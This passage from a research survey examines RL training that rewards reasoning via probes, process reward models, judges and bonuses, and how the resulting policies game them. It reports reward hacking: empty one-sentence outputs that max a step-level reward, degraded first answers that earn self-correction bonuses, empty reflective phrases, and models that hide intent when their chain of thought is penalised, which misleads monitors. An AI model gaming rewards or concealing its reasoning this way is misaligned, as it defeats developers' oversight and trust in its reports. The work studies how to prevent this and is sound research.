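The multiplied reward caused no collapse. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, against 58.3% for the model trained on the outcome check alone, but this 2.8-point gain may be due to chance. The 8,000 test outputs were 16 attempts at each of 500 problems, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all the outputs as independent gives a p-value below 0.001, which overstates the evidence. Using one output per problem gives a p-value of about 0.18 but discards most of the data. Comparing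 the average for each problem would have been better than either test. Of the 500 problems, 94 also overlapped with the outcome-trained model's training problems.

The second method used the probe to choose which samples to learn from. The policy wrote eight attempts per problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update. Their rewards came only from the outcome check. This gained 1.5 points, which is not a secure result either. The effect on format was clearer, as the average number of answers per output halved from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret this as a policy that commits to an answer early and gets it right. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of the outputs contained no answer.

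They also propose a third role for the probe, which they programmed but did not test. In the group method described in the first section, the probe's average score on the other attempts could replace the group's mean reward. This would change how noisy the updates are but not which outputs they favour in the long run, so the policy would gain nothing by raising its probe score. The approach is sound in theory, but it also means the policy could not learn anything from the probe beyond what the outcome check rewards.

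Only selection among finished answers produced a reliable gain. The multiplied reward still shows that the same probe need not ruin a policy if only correct answers earn a reward. However, it needs an exact outcome check, which developers lack on the tasks where a detector would be most valuable. The next section covers other training runs with such a check.

All these results come from a student report on one task, with one training algorithm and one small model. The probe worked about as well on a model three times the size (AUROC 0.974), but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward experiments on that model. Their probe detects correctness rather than a named behaviour such as checking. If anything, this should have made it a safer reward, since the developer wants correctness and checking is only a means to it. If a detector of checking failed as a reward, the failure might be harder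 to notice, because a policy can add empty checks without losing accuracy.

### Reward models and judging models

Similar failures occur with other detectors. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a policy against a learned reward model on a number puzzle much like Countdown. Without a KL penalty or a restriction on unlikely tokens, performance quickly dropped to zero. The reward model still distinguished good solutions from bad ones to some extent. In one sample, a solution that reached 22 instead of 24 scored 3.3, while a correct solution to a different puzzle scored 6.0. But a moderate score was enough for the policy to settle on wrong answers late in training.

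Process reward models score individual steps, which should make them harder to fool. The preprint *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, each as the only reward for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Both runs used the group method and trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Both ended with high rewards and almost no correct answers, though they got there in different ways.

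The first reward model, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of eventual success, and the policy's reward was the model's estimate at the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

The second detector, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 steps of training, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contained no error that could lower the reward.

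Tiwari and colleagues then did what Yeung and Ramaswamy had not, and changed the wording while trying to keep the mathematics fixed. They rephrased the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 to the reward, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of it, which suggests that at least 43% of the gain depended on wording. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because a paraphrase can preserve a solution's length, number of steps and apparent thoroughness, and a reward model may respond to all of these.

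An earlier test in the same paper makes this result more striking. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the rewards barely changed, by 0.02 on average for Skywork. A developer who had run only that test would have concluded that style didn't affect the detector. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier test used a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters and the training run used one with 1.5 billion. Still, performative drift would produce this contrast.

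The experiment cannot show a loss of ability, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start. It resembles the hard problem in the theory section's worked example in this respect. A policy that started at 50% on easier problems might have improved at first.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluating model's answers to questions about each output. Accuracy rose strongly at first, then levelled off. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The late outputs repeated the final answer excessively or called it "the only logical conclusion" without giving an argument.

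This is the best evidence here against a rule that a detector's score must never be the whole reward. The early gain was real, and a developer who watched accuracy on a separate set of problems could have stopped training in time to keep it. In the paper, giving the evaluator the true answer for ten per cent of the prompts, or even one per cent, prevented the collapse. This takes far less checking than the multiplied reward, which requires checking every outcome, but somebody must still know some of the answers.

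### Detectors used as penalties

Adding a second detector to repair a weak one can give training another target. In two runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. It earned 1 for the correct choice, minus a penalty for deferring to the user, which a judging model assessed from its explanation. Training lowered the judge's score, but on the same outputs a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the truth) gave slightly higher readings than before.

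A further run added the probe's reading as a second penalty. Training lowered the reading by more than one standard deviation but did not measurably change the judge's score or accuracy. The weights may partly explain this. Lowering the probe's reading by one standard deviation earned as much reward as taking the judge's score from 100 to 0, so it was far easier to earn reward by lowering the probe's reading. This was a single run with a single pair of weights, so it is a reason for caution about combining detectors but doesn't prove that combining them can't work.

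OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising unwanted thoughts led models to conceal their intent while some of the misbehaviour continued. OpenAI has since addressed this concern in its training guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that the September 2026 guidelines say automated graders should have no access to a model's chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering) during reinforcement learning. This is meant to keep that reasoning useful to the people and programs that monitor it.

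Taken literally, the rule excludes any word count, judging model or process reward model that scores the chain of thought. A probe is a less clear case because it reads activations rather than text, but the experiments above give little reason to treat it more leniently. The rule can also be broken by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

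## Training runs that add a reasoning bonus to a reward for correct answers

A developer who can check final answers can reward correct ones and add a smaller bonus for the reasoning they want to encourage, instead of using the detector's score as the whole reward. The correctness term should prevent the total collapses described in the previous section, because a policy that stopped solving problems would lose most of its reward. But the policy can still increase the sum by giving up a little of one term to gain more of the other. The training runs below show several ways this happens, along with some cases where a bonus helped.

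### Why a bonus for self-correction can pay for mistakes

Self-correction seems the safest behaviour to reward, because a program can detect it without reading the reasoning. The policy gives a first answer, reconsiders it and gives a final one. If the first is wrong and the final one is right, the policy has corrected an error. The program checks only the two answers, so a stock phrase can't pass for a correction.

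Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, show that such a bonus can still go wrong. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, ρ the share of wrong first answers that the policy repairs, and δ the share of right first answers that it spoils. Then

final accuracy = a(1 − δ) + ρ(1 − a)

net repairs = ρ(1 − a) − δa

A bonus for net repairs can rise even when the policy's first and final answers both become less accurate. Net repairs are final accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, which seems a fair measure of what reconsidering adds. With ρ = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and first-answer accuracy a = 0.6, final accuracy is 0.70 and net repairs are 0.10. If a falls to 0.5, final accuracy falls to 0.65 but net repairs rise to 0.15, which increases the bonus by half.

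Whether this raises the total reward depends on the weight of the bonus. In the example, the drop in a lowers final accuracy by 0.05 and raises net repairs by 0.05, so worse first answers leave the total reward unchanged if the two have equal weight and increase it if the bonus weighs more. In general, the break-even weight is (1 − ρ − δ)/(ρ + δ). It falls as the policy gets better at repairing, and is only 0.25 at ρ = 0.7, so a fixed weight that is safe early in training can become unsafe later.

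Dropping the bonus only partly removes the problem. If the reward is final accuracy alone, an extra right first answer raises the expected reward by only 1 − ρ − δ, or 0.5 in the example, because the policy would have repaired some of the wrong ones anyway. The calculation also holds ρ and δ fixed, which makes the bonus look better than it should. A policy that writes a wrong first answer when it could have answered correctly can repair the mistake almost every time, so ρ would probably rise as *a* fell.

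The way training assigns credit adds to this. In the run that Lin and colleagues use as their baseline, an attempt earns 1 for a right final answer plus a bonus for a repair, and every token in the attempt gets the same credit. Suppose the repair bonus is 0.5 and the policy makes four attempts at a question:

| First answer | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
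| Right | Right | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 | +0.875 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −0.625 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.625 |

The update favours the wrong first answer in the second row more than twice as strongly as the right one in the first row.

### What happened to first answers

Lin and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about videos, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model saw a coarse preview of the video and up to eight sharper frames, then gave a first answer. It could then keep that answer, look at the same frames again or search the video for more frames. The table gives the accuracy of the first and final answers, in per cent, on three benchmarks.

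| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Final correctness plus repair bonus | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4 / 60.1 | 60.3 / 60.8 | 64.2 / 64.5 |
| MLVU | 65.9 / 65.5 | 65.9 / 67.8 | 69.9 / 71.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3 / 57.6 | 57.9 / 61.2 | 62.3 / 65.2 |

The paper calls the effect "confidence erosion", which is a bit strong for these numbers. First-answer accuracy stalled, falling by at most 0.4 points, and final accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. The run is still disappointing compared with the last column, where both answers improved. No matched run rewarded final correctness without the repair bonus, so we can't tell how much of the stall the bonus caused. The formula above implies that some of it would be expected even without the bonus.

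The paper's method starts by crediting the tokens of the first answer only for that answer's own correctness. A wrong first answer then loses credit even if the policy later corrects it. On Video-MME, this change alone raised first-answer accuracy by 0.7 points and final accuracy by 0.8. These gains are small and come from a single run per configuration, so they only weakly support the theory. Larger gains came from preventing the reflection training from interfering with the first answer through shared parameters. Extra training on answers the original model already had right added 1.3 points to first-answer accuracy, and removing the part of each reflection update that opposed the first-answer update added 1.2.

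The method also includes an adaptive weight, which increases the reward for right first answers whenever first-answer accuracy drops below a floor. Lin and colleagues added it together with two other changes, and first-answer accuracy fell from 62.3% to 62.0%, so there is no sign that it helped. Raising the penalty for spoiled answers from 1.5 to 2.0 didn't help either. It lowered final accuracy and cut the share of questions on which the model searched for more footage by a third.

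On the questions where they searched, the two trained models each corrected just over 26% of their wrong first answers. But the model trained with the paper's method had been right 49.8% of the time before searching, compared with 37.2% for the baseline. This suggests that the gain came from better first answers rather than better correction, though the comparison is rough because each model chose which questions to search on.

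### Two attempts to block the exploit

An earlier method, SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, tries to protect first answers with two stages of training. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, re-implemented it. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a KL penalty keeps first answers close to those of the starting model. In the second stage, both answers earn 1 if right, and the second also earns a progress bonus of

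α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Abbasloo and Cheng used α = 10. This is the net-repair bonus again, at ten times the weight of a correct answer. If the first answer received credit for all of this reward, then with ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 every point of first-answer accuracy lost would gain 3.5 points of reward. The method therefore relies heavily on the first stage leaving the policy with a habit of real correction, and on the KL penalty.

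The results are mixed. With Qwen3-8B, first-answer accuracy over nine benchmarks was 55.3% after SCoRe and 54.1% after training on answer correctness alone. With Gemma-2 9B, it was lower after SCoRe, at 32.9% compared with 37.0%. This gap looks like the exploit, but it may have other causes. Half of the 100 training steps were designed to keep first answers close to those of the starting model, whose accuracy was 27.0%. About 5% of SCoRe's first answers during training were unreadable, and its three runs differed widely.

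Abbasloo and Cheng report that the exploit itself, in which training degrades the first answer so that there is always something to correct, has occurred in their own codebase. They designed their reward and their checks with it in mind. In their method, the policy gives an answer, argues against it in a separate context, rules on whether the opposing answer is right, and then answers again. Only the answering turns and the ruling earn rewards:

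- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong
- 0.4 for a correct ruling
- −0.5 for abandoning a right answer, or for rejecting a right challenge and staying wrong

A policy that is right throughout and also rules correctly earns 2.4. A policy that starts with a wrong answer and then reaches the right one also earns 2.4 if the challenge it faced was wrong, but only 1.4 if the challenge was right. A deliberate first mistake therefore cannot increase the reward, and it lowers the reward whenever the policy fails to recover.

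Their checks found no sign of the exploit in the reported runs. First-answer accuracy did not fall at matched training steps, and averaged 55.6% on Qwen3-8B at the end. The policy had also not learned to copy whatever the challenge proposed. Its final answer matched the challenger's 39–42% of the time when training rewarded the ruling, and about 70% when the ruling was absent or training rewarded only the first answer. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model that rejected every challenge would also pass all of these checks.

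They also trained versions with and without each part of the reward, a comparison that Lin and colleagues did not run. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Gave up a right answer | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| Answer correctness only | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| Second pass with nothing to respond to | 15.0% | 60.7% |
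| SCoRe | 12.2% | 64.9% |
| Full exchange, ruling required but unpaid | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Full exchange, ruling paid | 1.0% | 73.5% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding the final answer after a challenge, which is an ordinary outcome check in a harder situation. The bonus for a correct ruling added another three points, but the version without that bonus varied by more than two points between runs.

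A further test gave both versions the same first answers and the same challenges. The version trained with the bonus kept right answers 6.2 points more often and accepted right challenges 7.6 points less often. The average of the two rates did not change measurably, but the odds ratio between switching when a switch was right and switching when it was wrong improved slightly. The bonus thus made the model less willing to change its answers, and perhaps a little better at judging when it should. This is a modest improvement given that the bonus has an exact detector, a program that checks the ruling against the known answer.

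Training mainly stopped the Qwen model from giving up right answers when challenged, and did little to improve its ability to find errors that nobody had pointed out. Over the nine benchmarks, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 53.3% before a challenge to 50.0% after it, while the fully trained model's went from 55.6% to 55.9%. The added stability is still useful, and a reward for correctness alone did not provide it. During the correctness-only run, first-answer accuracy on the test questions rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of right answers that the model gave up under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

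### A bonus for every useful step

Most reasoning has no exact check like the one for self-correction, so a bonus for it needs a judge. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, used a judge to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions to a finished sequence. The last, called Fine Cut, was by far the longest, taking the untrained model 87 turns on average. The model could inspect frames, analyse audio and run editing software, and it received an outcome reward for the file it delivered.

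The judging model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn three times. A turn earned +1 for new and relevant information drawn from an observation, for a verified correction, or for an edit that advanced the task. Routine work earned 0. An error, or a claim to have verified something without doing so, earned −1. The program compared each score with those of other attempts at the same turn number, and added the result to the outcome signal:

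a = a(outcome) + λ × a(process)

with λ = 0.5. These are demanding criteria, in the same spirit as the rule in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* that a reflection must judge the previous step truthfully. The judge also never saw the model's reasoning text, only its actions and what the tools returned, so careful-sounding thoughts could not impress it.

Even so, after about 30 of the 50 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The table shows how the final models behaved on 81 tasks from films outside the training set. The last column shows a run, discussed below, in which the bonus gradually decreased to zero.

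| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fixed bonus | Fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Fine Cut score | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns with reflective wording | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

With the fixed bonus, the model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or text before delivering anything. It scored 0.482 on choosing shots, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about what selecting every clip would have earned. The scoring rules may partly explain this, because an inspection that finds something new can earn +1 however late it comes, while writing the answer file is routine and may earn nothing. The judge penalised repetition only if the model issued exactly the same command and got the same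 result three turns running.

This failure differs from the empty phrases in the previous section. Many of the inspections may have been genuine, but there were too many of them. Stricter criteria for each step would not fix that, because the harm came from their total number. It still fits the definition of performative drift, since a high process reward late in training no longer went with a well-edited trailer.

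The last row of the table deserves some caution. Zhao and colleagues counted a turn as reflective if its reasoning matched a list of expressions such as "wait", "my mistake" or "try again", and they note that a match does not establish a real correction. The judge was never given this text, so it could not have rewarded the words directly. Longer reasoning also gives more chances for a match, and the model in the last column wrote the longest reasoning. Compared with the outcome reward alone, the fixed bonus produced more reflective wording but a lower score, while the fading bonus produced even more reflective wording and the highest score. A developer could therefore have learned very little from this count alone about which run was going well.

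### Fading the bonus out

The run with the fading bonus started from the fixed-bonus model as it stood at update 20. From there, the weight followed

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. It fell to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25, and stayed at zero from update 30 onwards. The last 20 updates therefore used only the outcome reward. Since both runs share their first 20 updates, the gap between 0.334 and 0.447 arose after that point, when the only planned difference between them was the weight.

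A developer can judge whether the bonus was worth having by comparing scores with the outcome-only run. On the three shorter kinds of task, the bonus made almost no difference, with an average score of 0.568 against 0.559. Nearly all of the overall gain came from Fine Cut, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293.

Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible reason. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, which works badly if the attempt mixes good and bad turns. In the untrained model's attempts at Fine Cut, the judge marked 17% of turns as positive and 36% as negative, compared with 43–55% positive and only 9–12% negative on the other tasks. So a judge that could tell good turns from bad could help more on Fine Cut.

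There are some reasons to discount the result. Each variant was trained only once, and the four repeated evaluations measure only the variation between attempts by the finished model. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval from 20 to 30 after seeing where the fixed bonus failed, which a developer with a new task could not do. The Fine Cut score comes entirely from another judging model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may share some biases with the process judge, a different model from the same family. On the two kinds of task that a program scored, the fading bonus scored 0.017 lower on choosing shots and 0.052 higher on ordering them.

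*ExpRL* follows the same order, but its judge-scored rewards end before ordinary training on answers begins. It reports gains when attempts are few, which fits the theoretical case for using a crude detector to get started. Both schemes remove the reasoning reward before training ends. This limits how long training can push the policy towards whatever the judge gets wrong, although habits from the early phase can persist. In the trailer study, the model still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model 20 updates after its bonus had vanished.

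### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Instead of removing the bonus after a while, a developer can make it depend on the answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run that failed for lack of this rule. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, and its reward was

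F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The other terms penalise the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Every term counts whether or not the answer is right, so an answer copied from an irrelevant passage still earns the grounding reward.

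At step 500, the model's answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%. At step 1302 the run broke down, with outputs so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but it happened again at step 1416.

The remedy was an outcome gate. Writing B for the sum of all the behaviour terms, the new reward was

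reward = F1 + g × B, where g = F1 × 1/(1 + exp(−F1))

The factor g is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose the behaviour terms add up to 0.5. The two rewards then compare as follows:

| Answer | Ordinary sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (F1 = 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half right (F1 = 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Right (F1 = 1) | 1.50 | 1.37 |

The ordinary sum gives a well-behaved but half-right answer the same reward as a fully right answer with no behaviour bonus, while the gate gives the half-right answer a third less.

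A smooth gate gives different rewards to answers that are wrong to different degrees, so the attempts in a group are less likely to tie than with an all-or-nothing gate. Verma argues for the smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this kind of training doesn't need a differentiable reward, since it uses only the reward's value.

The gate also switches off the penalties when F1 is 0, because B contains them as well as the grounding reward. A wrong answer after twenty repeated searches is then penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. A developer who wants to discourage wasted searches could gate only the positive terms.

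The comparison runs give some support to both the behaviour terms and the gate. A run with the terms but no gate survived, though it did worse than the gated one. The matched run on F1 alone, without any bonus, collapsed by about step 600 and made large numbers of needless tool calls. Verma suggests that a single reward is more likely to stop providing a signal than several different rewards are to all stop at the same time. That is reasonable but untested, and the runs meant to isolate the individual behaviour terms were unfinished when the book appeared.

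This evidence comes from one practitioner's self-published book, and it concerns tool use rather than checking or backtracking. Verma initially compared models on about 36 questions per benchmark, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 points on each. Two later evaluations of the best gated agent, with 500 questions per benchmark, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book doesn't resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in exact match that revealed the original failure. The evidence that the ungated run eventually broke down doesn't depend on such small differences, but the estimated size of the gate's benefit does.

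Yeung and Ramaswamy also used an outcome gate, multiplying a probe's score by an outcome check. This reward too avoided the collapse that the probe caused on its own.

### What an outcome gate cannot do

A gate needs an outcome check, so it can't be used on tasks such as writing proofs. It also needs a policy that succeeds fairly often. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the gate blocks every bonus, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. Verma acknowledges this and recommends training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems before using a gate. But the main reason for wanting a reasoning reward was to help with hard problems, on which nearly every attempt fails. A gate makes the bonus safer by withdrawing it from those problems, whereas a bonus that fades out is still available on them at the start of training.

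A gate that pays the bonus only for correct answers doesn't stop the policy from adding empty reasoning phrases on easy problems. Suppose four attempts at a question are all correct, and one contains an empty "let me check that", for which the detector pays a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.043. The group method from the first section therefore gives the attempt with the empty phrase +1.73 and the others −0.58. A group with one correct answer and three wrong ones would produce the same values. Without the bonus, the four rewards would have been equal and the group would have had no effect on training.

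Shrinking the bonus from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation still gives +1.73. When the attempts' rewards are otherwise equal, the division scales any difference, however slight, up to a full-sized update. As a policy improves, more of its groups consist entirely of correct answers, so the detector's output determines a growing share of the updates. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as Lin and colleagues do, at least keeps a small bonus small. A bonus of 0.1 would then give the decorated attempt +0.075.

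The drift is hard to notice because it need not reduce accuracy. Answers still pass the outcome check and the detector's score still rises, while the policy writes more and more empty checks. The direct effects are longer outputs and a detector that no longer distinguishes real checks from empty ones. People and programs that monitor the model by reading its reasoning also get a false impression of how carefully it works.

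Gating the bonus on a correct answer also fails to separate good reasoning from luck. A response that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel gets the full bonus if its text looks careful. Shao and colleagues set out to fix this same weakness in final-answer rewards. A matched run without the bonus would show whether the extra reflective text came with extra accuracy. Testing whether the text contributes to a particular answer requires removing or altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

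## Whether reflective text does any work in trained models

Models write empty reflection even when the reward does not target it. An outcome reward makes an empty "let me check that" more likely whenever it appears in a successful attempt, and little counteracts this unless the reward also penalises length. Empty checks in a trained model's output therefore do not show that rewards from a detector caused them. To measure a reasoning reward's effect, a developer needs to know how much empty reflection the model would have written without it.

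### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* tracks the reflective word "wait" across 120 models and training checkpoints, using competition mathematics problems. For 18 of these, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait", without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the 18 models still wrote the word less than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One model with 32 billion parameters reached 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. No other reflective opening on the paper's list, such as "hmm" or "let me check", replaced it.

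Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. After general pretraining, the model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens. After mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. The checkpoints show the stage at which the word became common, but not which documents were responsible.

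The effect of subsequent reinforcement learning on the rate of "wait" depends on the training recipe. In the released OLMo-3 run that trained the base model directly, the rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4. If the developers had added a bonus for "wait" to that run, they might well have attributed the increase to the bonus. After 400 steps of a different recipe on the same base model, the rate was 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times for the released run.

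Training can also remove the word completely. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of training on outcomes, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, which would favour shorter text. But the word also disappeared in a repeat with a much higher limit.

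### When the word changes the answer

A model can benefit from "wait" even if it doesn't need it. Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 checkpoints of the older OLMo-2 models, all from before any reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint received problems with worked solutions that contained a planted error and ended with "Wait,". In 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model recovered from at least one of these errors.

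On school mathematics problems, the researchers compared three endings to the faulty solution: nothing, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". The results fit a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A₁ + (1 − e) × A₀

Here e is the share of outputs that go on to name an error, and A₁ is the accuracy after the full admission. A₀ is the accuracy with nothing added, counting only right answers that name no error. If A₁ is 60% and A₀ is 20%, a checkpoint that names an error in 30% of outputs scores 32%, and one that does so in 80% scores 52%. In the formula, the word is useful only to the extent that the model goes on to name an error.

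The paper concludes that explicit reflection causes the gain. Adding the word is an intervention, so its overall effect on accuracy is well supported. The claim that naming the error produces the gain is less certain, because models may mostly name errors that are obvious and easy to fix.

The models had more trouble correcting their own errors. For these tests, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. On one mathematics set, the rate of explicit reflection had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of pretraining compute, while accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26. On a trivia set, the figures were 0.73 and 0.09. Reflection therefore rose more consistently with pretraining compute than successful correction did. The sets were small, with between 41 and 140 questions, and hard by construction. But these models had received no reward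 of any kind, so reflective text can increase without a matching improvement in correction even when no detector is involved.

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed how much a model reflects by editing its activations. They took the average activations just before a "wait", subtracted the average at the same tokens when no reflection followed, and added or removed the resulting direction. Adding it improved accuracy by up to 12% on mathematics and science benchmarks. Removing it shortened outputs by more than 32% with no significant loss of accuracy. These results are compatible because extra reflection can help on some problems even if the model could drop much of what it normally writes.

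### Performative chain of thought

Boppana and colleagues measured how early a model settles on its answer. They used multiple-choice questions and took three readings at successive points in the reasoning:

- A probe, trained on activations from all the tokens so far, predicted the model's final choice.
- A prompt interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- A second language model read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, if any.

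The reasoning is performative if the first two readings give the final answer long before the third. The probe has to pool information across many tokens, since probes that read a single token were right less than 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The table covers two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The gap measures how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader grew during the reasoning. Zero means they grew together. The last two columns show the results of stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident and using its prediction as the answer.

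| Model and questions | Gap | Tokens saved | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard set was still half its gap on the easy set. Even DeepSeek-R1 could skip a third of its text on hard questions without losing accuracy.

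Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, smaller models settled on their answers later, and the gap between probe and text was smaller at first. The same problems become easier for a policy as it improves during training, so its share of idle reflection could grow even if nobody rewards reflection. This is an inference from Boppana and colleagues' comparison of finished models, since they did not follow a model through training.

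They also checked whether reflective passages, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, coincide with real changes of belief. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 2.0 reflective passages per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The paper's abstract says that such passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. If all the responses were equally long, nearly a quarter of the reflective passages would come from the 215 responses with consistently high confidence.

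Individual passages are even harder to interpret. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times, but it did not do so on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the reflective passages tended to come before the shifts. Changing the window or the size of shift altered these patterns considerably.

Two of the paper's examples are at opposite extremes. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. In the other, it was asked about the output of a Python statement. Its text first favoured the answer for Python 2, but at step 38 it wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to that answer.

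A check can be real even if it leaves the model's belief unchanged, just as someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it. Boppana and colleagues accept that a model optimising only for accuracy could reasonably keep checking when it is already confident. The probe shows that the text did not change the answer, but it doesn't show whether the text could have changed it.

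### The priming experiment

Gandhi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the form of reasoning can help. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 60% of them, while a Llama model of the same size solved about 30%. The Qwen model had checked its work and backtracked from the start, but the Llama model rarely did either. To test whether this explained the difference, they taught the Llama model to check and backtrack before reinforcement learning began.

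In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles that showed specified behaviours, such as backtracking alone or backtracking with verification. Llama models were fine-tuned on 1,000 of these examples, then trained as usual with a reward for correct answers. Those that had learned backtracking improved about as much as Qwen, or more. Two control groups learned from examples with either no reasoning or placeholder tokens of matching length. Both ended at about 30–35% accuracy, so extra length alone did not help.

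Surprisingly, models primed on examples that contained the behaviours but all had wrong final answers did as well as models primed on correct solutions. The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected and rewritten to contain the behaviours. This version matched Qwen too, while a version trained on similar text with few of the behaviours improved little.

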